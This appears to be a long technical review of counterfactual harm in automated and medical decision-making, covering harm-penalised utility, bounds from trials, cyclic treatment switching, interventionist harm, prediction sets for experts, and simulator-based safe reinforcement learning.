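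A computer can also search for bounds when no formula is available. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, sample many SCMs that fit a set of observational data and calculate the counterfactual quantity in each. They use the method to study whether a score that predicts reoffending depends on race, age or sex, but it applies to any counterfactual probability with categorical data. The range of the calculated values approximates the bounds. Their average depends partly on the probabilities that the researchers assigned to the SCMs beforehand, because the data cannot distinguish between SCMs that fit equally well.

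### Replacing harm with its upper bound

When the true SCM is unknown, Richens and colleagues would replace the harm in the harm-penalised utility with an upper bound on the harm. If the utility is survival, the expected harm is at most min{p0, 1 − p1}, which we can estimate from a trial.

With this substitute, an agent with harm aversion λ chooses a drug over no treatment only if the gain in survival is at least λ times the upper bound. The gain equals expected benefit minus expected harm, and the upper bound is at least as large as the expected harm. So whenever the agent chooses a drug, the expected benefit is at least 1 + λ times the expected harm, as the original rule required.

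But treatments 1 and 2 now have the same harm of 0.2 and the same score of 0.8 − 0.2λ, so the agent may choose treatment 2, which is strictly harmful, over treatment 1, which harms nobody. The theorem that an agent maximising harm-penalised utility never makes such a choice holds only when the penalty uses the true harm.

The upper bound of 0.2 is also the death rate with the drug. The two are equal whenever that death rate is no higher than the survival rate without treatment. A guardrail that uses the bound would therefore calculate the same figure for each drug as one that defines harm as death, although the counterfactual definition was meant to improve on that calculation. The guardrails would differ only on withholding treatment, to which the bound assigns zero harm and the simpler definition assigns 50%.

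That difference makes the agent reluctant to treat anyone. With the true harms, it would never refuse treatment 1 and would refuse treatment 2 only when λ exceeded 3. With the upper bound, it would refuse both drugs once λ exceeded 1.5. Half of the patients would then die instead of a fifth, because the agent would be avoiding a harm that treatment 1 does not cause. For aripiprazole, under the rough assumptions above, the agent would prescribe nothing once λ exceeded about 0.7, whereas Richens and colleagues used values up to 100.

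Their formula for a death that has already occurred contains an error. Its upper bound on the probability that the patient would have lived without the drug is the death rate with the drug divided by the survival rate without it, which is 0.4 in this trial. The true probability for treatment 2 is 0.5, which is above that bound. The ratio should be inverted, and the upper bound is then 1.

The substitute becomes much more useful when researchers can divide patients into informative groups. Suppose an agent can choose between drugs C and D for each patient and knows whether the case is mild or severe. For mild cases it gives drug C at any level of harm aversion λ, because the upper bound on harm is zero and survival rises from 90% to 100%. For severe cases it gives drug D as long as λ is below 8, because survival rises by 80 percentage points and the upper bound is 10%. Overall, 95% of patients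 survive and the harm is at most 5%, so even a guardrail with a 5% limit would permit the policy when the SCM is unknown.

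## Three tuberculosis treatments: the case against counterfactual harm

The harm of drugs C and D was measured against no treatment. A new drug is usually compared with the current standard of care, which may itself have replaced an earlier treatment. Sawant and Stensrud argue that counterfactual harm can then lead doctors to replace one treatment with another until they return to the first.

The hypothetical example concerns patients with latent tuberculosis, which can turn into active disease and kill. Doctors can do nothing, prescribe strong antibiotics that make every patient nauseous, or prescribe weak antibiotics that have no side effects but rarely cure the patient. Half of the patients on strong antibiotics don't complete the course properly and develop tuberculosis that resists even strong drugs. An outcome's utility is its rank, from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

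| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong drugs | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak drugs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Expected utility | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

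As before, trials give only a range for the share of patients who gain from a switch. No two treatments have an outcome in common, so every patient who doesn't gain from a switch is worse off for it.

| Switch | Share who do better | Share who do worse |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

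Suppose doctors switch treatments whenever at least as many patients benefit as suffer. After a first trial, they adopt strong antibiotics, and after a second, they replace these with weak ones. But when they compare weak antibiotics directly with no treatment, they return to no treatment.

Knowing the joint counterfactual distribution would not help. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better whatever the treatment:

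| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The third row corrects a misprint in the paper, under which weak antibiotics would cure half of all patients. In the corrected table, exactly two thirds of patients do better after each of the three switches.

### Interventionist harm

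Sawant and Stensrud recommend a different definition, which comes from Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. A treatment causes interventionist harm if

E[U(Y1) | x] < E[U(Y0) | x],

where x stands for the patient's relevant features. These are the features that doctors have measured and for which they know whether the treatment raises or lowers the average outcome. The definition compares two averages, so a trial can settle it without any joint distribution. It cannot produce a circle either, because each treatment has a single expected utility and numbers have a fixed order. In the tuberculosis example all three figures are 3.5, so no switch causes interventionist harm.

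The ranking still depends on the utility scale. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the expected utility is about 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. If the utilities are instead 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the expected utilities are about 6.7, 5 and 5.8 respectively, which reverses the ranking. Sawant and Stensrud accept this and point out that health economists already have methods for eliciting such scales.

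A more serious problem is that interventionist harm does not distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Both raise average survival, so neither causes interventionist harm, although treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived. If doctors could test for robustness, treatment 2 would cause interventionist harm to robust patients. Whether the treatment counts as harmful therefore depends on what doctors have measured, even though measuring robustness does not change how many people the drug kills.

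Sarvet and Stensrud defend their definition with an argument from medical ethics. The ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that the duty not to harm includes a duty not to impose risks, and that doctors fulfil this duty by meeting a standard of due care. When trials show that a new drug is no worse on average than the old one, a doctor who prescribes it takes due care, even if some patients would have done better on the old drug. Sarvet and Stensrud infer that "first, do no harm" cannot simply mean avoiding counterfactual harm. This shows that causing counterfactual harm is not always wrong. A supporter of harm-penalised utility can agree, because an agent with any finite harm aversion can accept some harm for enough benefit.

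### Counting patients or adding up their losses

The circle arises because the doctors' rule counts the patients who gain or lose and ignores how much. In the population above, two thirds of patients gain one point at every switch and the other third lose two. Expected benefit and expected harm, as Richens and colleagues define them, are therefore both 2/3 of a point at each switch. Sawant and Stensrud recognise that counting patients gives escaping death the same weight as escaping nausea. They note that this problem does not arise if the only outcomes are survival and death, because everyone who gains then gains the same amount.

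Giving more weight to the patients who lose does not necessarily remove the circle. If each of them counts w times as much as a patient who gains, the circle in this population remains until w exceeds 2. With ten treatments, one can construct a circle in which nine tenths of patients gain one point at each step and the rest lose nine. That circle remains until w exceeds 9.

The circle also requires the default to change at each step. If "no treatment" stays the default throughout, strong antibiotics harm a third of the patients in the population above and weak antibiotics harm two thirds, so the ranking is consistent. But hospitals update their standard of care after successful trials, which raises the question of whether an agent that measured the size of each loss could still go round in a circle if its default changed.

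It could not, provided that it is averse to harm. The following proof is not taken from the literature, but it needs only the theorem that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility. Let B and H be the expected benefit and harm of switching from the current action to a new one. The agent switches only if B ≥ (1 + λ)H, with λ above zero. For every switch it makes,

change in expected utility = B − H ≥ λH.

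Any harmful switch the agent accepts therefore raises expected utility, and any harmless switch it accepts cannot lower it. The changes in expected utility around a circle of switches must add up to zero, so the agent cannot accept a circle that contains a harmful switch. In the tuberculosis example, the agent refuses all three switches because 2/3 is less than (1 + λ) × 2/3.

The rule is also transitive, so an agent that would switch from A to B and from B to C would also switch directly from A to C. This is because the gain in expected utility from A to C equals the sum of the gains on the two steps, while a patient's loss from A to C is never more than the sum of her losses on those steps.

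The drawback of this consistency is that an agent may refuse to switch in either direction, so its choice can depend on where it started. With λ = 4, a hospital that gives no treatment would again reject treatment 2, but a hospital that already uses treatment 2 would keep it, because withdrawing it has a benefit of 0.1 and a harm of 0.4. Survival would be 50% in the first hospital and 80% in the second, only because they started differently.

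### Whether counterfactual preferences are coherent

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend counterfactual preferences more generally in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. The usual test of coherence is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which include transitivity. Koch and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected counterfactual utility satisfies these axioms, as long as the description of each choice includes what would have happened under the alternatives. "Strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" are then different choices, so the three preferences in the tuberculosis example no longer form a circle.

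This answers the charge of contradiction, but doctors who follow the counting rule from one trial to the next would still return to the treatment they started with. As a practical remedy, Koch and colleagues suggest comparing all three treatments at once, using a utility that may depend on all three potential outcomes. Each treatment then has one score, so the ranking cannot be circular. But the ranking of two treatments may depend on what a third would have done, even if the third is unavailable.

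Koch and colleagues also restate a theorem about pairwise comparisons that treat both options alike. Such comparisons are transitive for every joint distribution only if they effectively ignore what would have happened otherwise. The theorem does not apply to the rule with the factor 1 + λ, because that rule favours the default and sometimes leaves two options unranked.

### One drug for men and women

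Harm-penalised utility belongs to a wider family that Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang call asymmetric counterfactual utilities. Under these utilities, it is worse for a drug to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. The researchers present this asymmetry as a version of "first, do no harm".

Sarvet and Stensrud question the asymmetry. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to a patient it would cure. The two decisions differ in value only if giving the drug counts as doing something and withholding it does not. When the choice is between two established drugs and there is no untreated group, it may be unclear which drug should be the default.

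Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl support the use of counterfactuals with an example that Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, examine in detail. In a trial, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, the sexes differ:

| Outside the trial | Women | Men |
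|---|---|---|
| Take the drug and recover | 19% | 49% |
| Take the drug and do not recover | 51% | 21% |
| Refuse the drug and recover | 21% | 21% |
| Refuse the drug and do not recover | 9% | 9% |

Combining these records with the trial happens to give exact answers. The calculation for men is the same as for treatment 2. When men choose for themselves, 70% recover, compared with 49% when everyone takes the drug, so the drug harms 21% of them. Any woman whom the drug would cure must either take it and recover or refuse it and stay ill. Only 28% of women do either, so the drug cures at most 28% of them. Since it raises women's recovery rate by 28 percentage points, it harms none of them. A trial alone would not reveal this difference between men and women, because it would show the same effect for both.

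Dawid and Senn accept the arithmetic but reject its use. Suppose doctors treat a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm, which corresponds to λ = 2. They will then refuse the drug to men, because the 49% probability of benefit is less than three times the 21% probability of harm. As a result, 21% of men will recover instead of 49%. More generally, a rule that does not maximise each patient's chance of recovery can only reduce the number of recoveries, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call such a rule ethical.

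Stated this way, the objection assumes that only the number of recoveries matters, which is the point in dispute. A related objection avoids this assumption. No man knows in advance how he would respond, so each has a 49% chance of recovering with the drug and a 21% chance without it. Most men who wanted to recover would presumably ask for the drug, and a doctor who refused it to protect them would be overriding their own judgement of the risk.

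Dawid and Senn also show how to use the records without any joint distribution. The trial and the records together reveal how patients would respond given what they want:

| | Share of group | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who want the drug | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Men who do not want it | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| Women who want the drug | 70% | 27% | 0 |
| Women who do not want it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

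If a doctor gives male patients the drug only when they want it, 70% of them will recover. Women should take the drug whether or not they want it. In Sarvet and Stensrud's terms, a patient's own preference is a relevant feature, and the drug causes interventionist harm to men who don't want it. Mueller and Pearl are therefore right that the records contain information that the trial lacks, but a doctor who can ask patients what they want does not need counterfactual harm to use it. If the patient is unconscious, the doctor must choose between a 49% chance of recovery with the drug and a 21% chance without it.

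Both analyses require the trial and the hospital records to describe similar people. Dawid and Senn doubt that they often do, and cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis drugs. Some of its centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under almost identical protocols. The patients in the two parts still differed considerably at the start, and those who took lumiracoxib had considerably different outcomes in each. Patients in a trial and patients in hospital records are likely to differ even more.

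### Revolvers with six and seven chambers

Dawid and Senn's deeper objection is that a patient's two potential outcomes may not both exist. They argue that assuming both exist makes sense only if the present state of the world completely determines the future, and that even then doctors could not use information they don't have. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, show how this matters for decisions with an example in which a person must choose one of two revolvers, spin its cylinder and fire it at himself. Each revolver contains one bullet, but one has six chambers and the other has seven. Anyone who wants to live should choose the revolver with seven.

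An agent with an asymmetric utility may refuse to switch to the safer revolver. Suppose the default is the revolver with six chambers, and the outcomes of the two spins are independent. The probability that switching to seven chambers saves a person who would have died is 1/6 × 6/7, or about 14.3%. The probability that it kills a person who would have lived is 5/6 × 1/7, or about 11.9%. The benefit is only 1.2 times the harm, so an agent with a λ above 0.2 keeps the deadlier revolver.

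Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the mistake to treating the result of a spin as a fixed fact about the person. No characteristic of the person predicts the result, so they replace each potential outcome with its probability and apply the utility to the probabilities. They then compare a 5/6 chance of survival with a 6/7 chance, and find that the second revolver harms nobody. On this view, an action harms a person if it worsens her chances, whether or not a second spin would have turned out better.

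The 11.9% disappears only because Gelman and Mikhaeil average over chance before comparing the options. Including chance in the model is not enough to remove it. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) sets out a compromise between Pearl and Dawid in which counterfactuals need not be deterministic, but it also treats the two spins as independent, so the 11.9% remains.

Koch and colleagues first respond by applying the same numbers to bail decisions. Before trial, 5/6 of arrestees are not rearrested if a judge releases them, compared with 6/7 if the judge imposes cash bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm done by the state might reasonably prefer release, so the preference that looked absurd for revolvers looks sensible here. The example is less convincing because bail also burdens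 people who would never have been rearrested. An ordinary utility that includes the burden of bail can lead to the same decision, as Koch and colleagues point out for utilities of this kind.

Their technical objections are stronger. A utility for outcomes of 0 and 1 does not determine a utility for probabilities, because formulas that agree at 0 and 1 can disagree in between. For the revolvers, one such formula favours seven chambers and another favours six. Gelman and Mikhaeil's version also violates independence, one of the standard axioms. Suppose option B saves everyone in population X and nobody in population Y, while option A does the reverse. Choosing B scores 0.5 in X and 0 in Y. A 40% chance of facing X and a 60% chance of facing Y still scores 0, so the 40% chance of the better situation adds nothing.

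The source of the uncertainty seems to matter more than the choice of formula. If a drug kills people with a particular gene, it harms a definite group, even if no doctor can identify them. If it kills by chance, as in Russian roulette, there is no such group, and Gelman and Mikhaeil's account fits better. A trial that records only survival cannot distinguish these two kinds of drug.

### Losses that a trial can settle

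The additive losses of Koch and Imai offer a partial way out, because a trial is enough to compare actions under them. Losses are utilities with the sign reversed, and an action's risk is its expected loss. In full, an additive loss has the form

ℓ(a; y0, y1, …) = w0(a, y0) + w1(a, y1) + … + c(y0, y1, …).

Each term w depends on the action and one potential outcome. The last term, c, may combine the outcomes in any way but must not depend on the action. A trial shows how each potential outcome is distributed, which is enough to compute the average of each w. A trial cannot determine the average of c, but that average is the same for every action, so it cancels when one risk is subtracted from another. The difference in risk between two actions is therefore identifiable even when neither risk is.

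With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, additivity can be tested with a condition that Li and Pearl call gain equality. The gain from treating a patient whom the drug saves plus the gain from treating one whom it kills must equal the gain from treating a patient who lives either way plus the gain from treating one who dies either way. Under harm-penalised utility, the first two gains are 1 and −(1 + λ), which add up to −λ, and the other two are zero. The utility is therefore additive only if λ is zero, which removes the penalty. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang's asymmetric utilities fail the test for the same reason.

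An agent with such a utility has to work with bounds on the harm. Sarvet and Stensrud describe a proposal by Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang to choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action. In the trial where a drug raises survival from 50% to 80%, the harm is between 0 and 20%, and treatment changes harm-penalised utility by 0.3 minus λ times the harm. Refusing treatment could lose up to 0.3 in utility, and giving it could lose up to 0.2λ − 0.3, so the agent treats as long as λ is at most 3. An agent that assumed the largest possible harm would be more cautious, refusing treatment when λ is above 1.5. Sarvet and Stensrud object that minimising regret departs from the classical principle of maximising expected utility.

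When there are only two actions, an ordinary loss can express any preference between them that an additive loss can. The difference between the two actions' losses is a term for Y0 plus a term for Y1, and an ordinary loss can assign each term to the action that produces that outcome. This supports Dawid and Senn in the setting they discuss, a choice between a drug and no treatment.

A third option changes the result, as the example of a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee shows. Suppose a crime costs 10, supervision costs 1 and detention, which prevents all crime, costs 3. Detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released costs another 4. In two towns, 30% of arrestees commit a crime under supervision, but the towns differ in what happens after release:

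| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a crime if released | 80% | 50% |
| Expected loss from release | 8 | 5 |
| Expected loss from supervision | 4 | 4 |
| Expected loss from detention | 3.8 | 5 |

The judge should detain arrestees in town A and supervise them in town B. Under an ordinary loss, supervision and detention must rank the same way in both towns, because each decision has the same results in both. The additive loss also depends on what release would have done. A trial that assigned the three decisions at random would reveal every figure in the table. Koch and Imai call this extra consideration the difficulty of a decision, meaning that a good outcome earns more credit when fewer of the alternatives would also have achieved it.

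The judge also worried about releasing people whom supervision would have stopped from committing a crime, and a penalty for that is not additive. But if supervision never causes anyone to commit a crime, such people must make up 50% − 30% = 20% of town B, and the results of a trial are then enough to calculate the penalty too. Koch and Imai prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, every counterfactual loss can be written in additive form if the actions can be ordered so that moving up the order never makes anyone's outcome worse.

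## Prediction sets for human experts: limiting harm with data and assumptions

Researchers can estimate harm from ordinary records and keep it below a limit if they make a suitable monotonicity assumption. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) does this for software that helps an expert classify something, such as a skin condition. The software shows the expert a short list of possible labels, called a prediction set, and the expert must choose from it. The software causes harm when the expert chooses the wrong label but would have chosen the right one without the list.

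If experts could ignore the list, they would have to judge when to trust it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether that freedom helps in a study with 2,751 participants. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others were only encouraged to. Those who had to choose from it were more accurate, even though this requirement is what makes harm possible.

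### The model and the definition

A classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The list contains the label with the highest score and every other label that scores at least 1 − t, where t is a threshold set by the designer. The list has one label when t = 0 and all of them when t = 1, in which case the expert in effect works alone.

The SCM has four equations:

X = f(V), L = g(V), S = s(t, X), A = k(W, V, S).

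X is the image or other information about the case, L the correct label, S the list and A the expert's answer. The noise V determines the case, and W represents the expert's individual characteristics. Nobody needs to know f, g or k, but the designer knows s. Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The default is an expert working alone, so Y0 is the outcome without the system and Y1 the outcome with it.

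For an expert who has answered alone, the harm that the system would have caused is

h = P(Y1 = 0 | X, L, A) if Y0 = 1, and h = 0 if Y0 = 0.

Richens and colleagues would start from an answer given with the system and ask what the expert would have said alone, whereas Straitouri and colleagues start from an answer given alone and ask what would have happened with the system. Straitouri and colleagues consider their approach more practical because nobody has to deploy a possibly harmful system to estimate its harm. Averaged over all cases, both definitions give the probability that Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0, so whatever identifies one average also identifies the other. The difference matters when someone judges a single case, such as an error that an expert has already made with the system.

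### Two monotonicity assumptions

Suppose that experts working alone have classified many cases, and that the designer has computed which lists the system would have shown them:

| | Correct label on the list | Correct label missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 78% | 2% | 80% |
| Wrong alone | 15% | 5% | 20% |

The system would certainly harm the 2%, because nobody can choose a label that is missing. Kallus described this kind of exception, in which one of the two options has the same outcome for everybody. The remaining uncertainty is about the 78%, some of whom might pick a wrong label from the shorter list.

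Counterfactual monotonicity rules that out by assuming that an expert who picks the correct label from a longer list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. The harm is then identifiable, and in this example it is exactly 2%. No experiment can verify the assumption, because an expert who has already judged a case with one list cannot judge it afresh with another.

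Interventional monotonicity concerns success rates instead of individual answers. It assumes that, in any given case, experts are at least as likely to succeed with the shorter list if it contains the correct label. This assumption follows from counterfactual monotonicity but is weaker, so it only bounds the average harm. In 15% of all cases, the correct label is on the list but experts working alone get the answer wrong. When the list contains the correct label, experts using it make at most as many errors, and any harm beyond the 2% minimum must be among the errors they make with it. The average harm is therefore between 2% and 17%.

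Interventional monotonicity can hold when counterfactual monotonicity fails. Suppose that half of all experts recognise a certain image unaided and 60% recognise it with a short list, so interventional monotonicity holds. If each expert's two answers are independent, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of experts would be right unaided and wrong with the list, but counterfactual monotonicity requires that figure to be zero.

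Straitouri and colleagues checked the weaker assumption with the answers from the earlier study. They had too few answers per image to test each image separately, so they grouped images by correct label and difficulty. Participants did better with shorter lists that contained the correct label, unless the task was too easy. This supports the assumption for groups of images, although the assumption has to hold for every image.

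The upper bound can be far too high. If the list contains every label, the system changes nothing and harms nobody, yet the bound equals the expert's whole error rate, 20% in the example. In one experiment described below, the bound was about 23% at every threshold, so a 5% limit on the bound would rule out all thresholds, including the one at which the system does nothing.

Testing the lists on people would give a better bound without either assumption. Suppose that in 3% of all cases, experts answer wrongly even though their list contains the correct label. The harm is then at most 2% + 3% = 5%. The test can use old cases with known labels, so a wrong answer need not hurt anyone.

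### Choosing the threshold

Straitouri and colleagues adapt conformal risk control, which chooses a threshold that keeps an expected loss within a limit, to keep harm below a limit α. Under counterfactual monotonicity, their version works as follows.

1. Collect n cases with known labels and record experts' answers without the system. These are the calibration data.
2. For each threshold t, count the cases in which the expert was right but the list would have omitted the correct label. Call this number m.
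3. Accept the threshold if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next case as harmed, which makes the test stricter when data is limited. With 499 cases and a 1% limit, a threshold passes if m is at most 4. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold passes a 1% limit, even if the list contains every label.

Raising the threshold only adds labels, so m cannot increase. Every threshold above the lowest accepted one is therefore also accepted, and the designer can choose the most accurate of them.

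If only interventional monotonicity holds, the designer must control the upper bound on harm. This also means limiting the number of cases where the expert would be wrong without the list and the correct label is on it. Those are the cases where the list could help, so this requirement favours lists that omit the correct label.

If counterfactual monotonicity holds, and the calibration data and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that the system harms the new case is at most α. This probability is an average over new cases and over the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. A system could therefore meet a 1% limit even if the probability of harm were 0.5% for half of those calibration sets and 1.5% for the other half. The harm could also fall entirely on the tenth of patients who have a particular disease, in which case 10% of them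 would receive a wrong diagnosis because of the system.

Straitouri and colleagues state in a corollary that the accepted thresholds are exactly those with average harm within the limit. Their theorem does not support this, because an unrepresentative calibration set can lead the procedure to accept a threshold that is slightly too low. A larger problem arises if counterfactual monotonicity is false, because the procedure then limits only the lower bound on harm (2% in the example).

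### Accuracy and harm in the experiments

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 photographs of everyday things, such as bears, bottles and ovens, with 16 possible labels. The researchers who created the data had distorted each photograph to several degrees and collected 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone. At the three levels of distortion that Straitouri and colleagues used, these people were right about 90%, 86% and 77% of the time. Five classifiers supplied the scores for the lists. On the most distorted images, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%.

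Each of the 50 repetitions used a random tenth of the images for calibration and the rest for testing, with harm limits of 1% and 5%. The accepted thresholds typically kept harm within the limit, but the method often rejected other thresholds that would have done so too. Larger calibration sets made the method less conservative.

These data contain no answers from people who were shown lists, so accuracy with the system had to be predicted with a statistical model of people's choices. The predictions were checked against 194,407 answers from the earlier study, which together covered every list that one of the classifiers could produce on the most distorted images. The measured accuracy differed from the predictions but followed the same trend.

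The system caused some harm whenever the threshold was below 1. This result does not depend on monotonicity, since the lists sometimes omitted a correct label that a participant had chosen without help. On the most distorted images, harm at the most accurate thresholds exceeded the 1% limit, so a designer who enforced the limit would have to accept more errors overall. The conflict does not look severe, because Straitouri and colleagues describe the harm at those thresholds as close to 1%. There was hardly any conflict on clearer images.

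The theorem about benefit and harm explains how accuracy can rise along with harm. In the example above, accuracy with the lists is 93% − 3% = 90%, compared with 80% alone. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the system changes 12% of answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. A shorter list might correct 14% and make 3% wrong, which would raise accuracy to 91% but exceed a 2% limit on harm.

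This measure of harm counts every wrong answer equally. In medicine, mistaking a cancer for a rash is worse than confusing two rashes, so a limit on how many diagnoses the prediction sets spoil could still permit the most serious errors. Straitouri and colleagues recognise this and suggest weighting errors by their consequences.

### What an agent in an open environment lacks

The method works here largely because researchers can observe the default, an expert working alone, before anyone uses the system. Each answer is also either right or wrong, and the correct label stays the same whatever the expert says. The system acts only by removing options, so its designer knows without an experiment that every expert fails when the correct label is missing, and can plausibly assume that removing wrong labels does no damage.

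An AI agent that sends messages or spends money has few of these advantages. Records of the default may exist if people already do the same job, but not for new kinds of tasks. Outcomes vary by degree, may take months to appear, and depend on what the agent does. Most methods for building prediction sets assume that the outcome does not depend on the action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) drops that assumption and builds a separate set for each action. But an agent can cause events that would not otherwise have happened, so we cannot use a rule of its design to identify which cases must end badly, and monotonicity has no obvious justification.

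The requirement that new cases resemble the calibration data can fail even for lists of labels. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), a person and an AI system exchange sets several times. Each set from the system can change what the person does next, so records collected beforehand are no longer reliable for calibration.

### Letting the expert answer first

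In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for monotonicity by having the expert propose a set of plausible labels first. The AI system then removes some labels and adds others. If the expert's set contains the correct label, the system must remove it with probability at most ε. If the expert's set lacks the correct label, the system must add it with probability at least 1 − δ. Within these limits, the system makes the final set as small as possible. The best solution applies one score threshold to the labels the expert proposed and another to the rest.

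Both sets exist for the same case, so once the correct label is known, anyone can check whether the system removed it without estimating a counterfactual. However, the guarantee covers only the final set, and an expert may still choose a wrong label from a set that contains the right one.

A second version handles experts who change their behaviour as they get used to the system. After each case, once the correct label is known, it adjusts the threshold for removing labels. If the system removed a correct label that the expert proposed, the threshold becomes more lenient by η(1 − ε), where η is a fixed step size. If the system kept the label, the threshold becomes stricter by ηε. With ε = 5%, the adjustment after one error offsets the adjustments after 19 successes, which holds the long-run error rate near 5%. This method requires prompt feedback on every case, and it can respond to an error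 only after it happens.

### Refugees, patients and simulated vehicles

For refugee placement, the default is a policy that an agency used in the past. Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, study algorithms that assign a group of refugees to locations to maximise the predicted number who find work. They count a group as harmed if fewer of its members find work than would have under the old policy, so one refugee's job loss can be offset by another's gain.

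An algorithm cannot harm a group if it keeps the old policy's placement for everyone who found work under it, since the others have no job to lose. But nobody knows who will find work until after the placement. Lee and colleagues therefore use past groups to train a model that adjusts the employment predictions for new groups.

They tested it on synthetic groups of 100 refugees, with employment predictions that were 60% too high or too low. When the old policy was the best possible one with half of its placements shuffled, the adjustment reduced the share of groups harmed from 41% to 33.9%. When all the placements were shuffled, it did not help (15.6% without it and 16% with it). Even an algorithm that knew the true employment probabilities harmed 13.6% of groups in the half-shuffled case. No policy has a higher expected number of jobs than this algorithm, so these groups were harmed only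 in the sense that the old placements happened to turn out better, which is the same difficulty as with the two revolvers.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies a harm penalty to sequences of decisions, including HIV treatment. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a high total reward, and here the reward is the patient's outcome minus a multiple of the share of similar patients harmed. For outcomes that follow a normal distribution, that share is

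Φ(−d / √(σ0² + σ1² − 2ρσ0σ1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the average gain, σ0 and σ1 are the standard deviations under the two actions, and ρ is the correlation between a patient's two outcomes. The data cannot reveal ρ. With the rough figures used earlier for aripiprazole (a gain of 10.4 points and standard deviations of 25), the share harmed is 38% if ρ = 0, 18% if ρ = 0.9 and 0.2% if ρ = 0.99. The method's developers recommend trying a plausible range of correlations, which at least shows how far the result depends on them.

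A simulator can replay the same events with a different action, so no one has to guess how the outcomes under the two actions are correlated. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, use such replays to train simulated vehicles. Standard methods penalise every violation of a safety rule, even if the vehicle starts so close to a wall that it cannot avoid a crash. Vaskov and colleagues penalise only the violations that a default policy would have avoided. Their hand-designed default essentially brakes as hard as possible. The simulator runs it for four or five steps with the same noise, such as the same road friction, and a learned estimate covers later steps.

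They compared this with a constraint based on the default's average result, which resembles interventionist harm. Each constraint came in two versions, one for the size of the excess violation and one for its probability. The table gives the probability that the trained vehicle did harm:

| Constraint | Rover in a corridor | Tractor-trailer parking |
|---|---|---|
| Average result, size | 5% | 14% |
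| Average result, probability | 3% | 18% |
| Same noise, size | 5% | 11% |
| Same noise, probability | 2% | 17% |

The best of the other methods reached 4% for the rover and 16% for the tractor-trailer. Counterfactual constraints did best in both tasks, though a different version was best in each, and they beat the best constraint based on averages by only one to three percentage points.

These results rely on full access to the simulator's noise. Without it, someone has to infer the noise from what the vehicle did, and Vaskov and colleagues call defining the right distribution an active area of research.

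## Three samplers for one simulator: counterfactuals in learned world models

The vehicle simulator could replay an event because it had access to its own random numbers. A learned world model also draws random numbers, so a guardrail could run it in pairs, once with the default action and once with the proposed one, and count how often the default turns out better. The count depends on how the model handles its random numbers in the second run of each pair, and a model can make excellent predictions whichever way it handles them.

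Suppose a model has learned that 50% of patients survive without a drug and 80% survive with it. To simulate an untreated patient, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and the patient survives if u is below 0.5. A programmer could write the run with the drug in at least three ways:

| Program | Patient survives with the drug if | Harm | Benefit | Chance that a patient who died on the drug would have lived |
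|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same draw | u is below 0.8 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Fresh draw | a new number v is below 0.8 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Reversed draw | 1 − u is below 0.8 | 20% | 50% | 100% |

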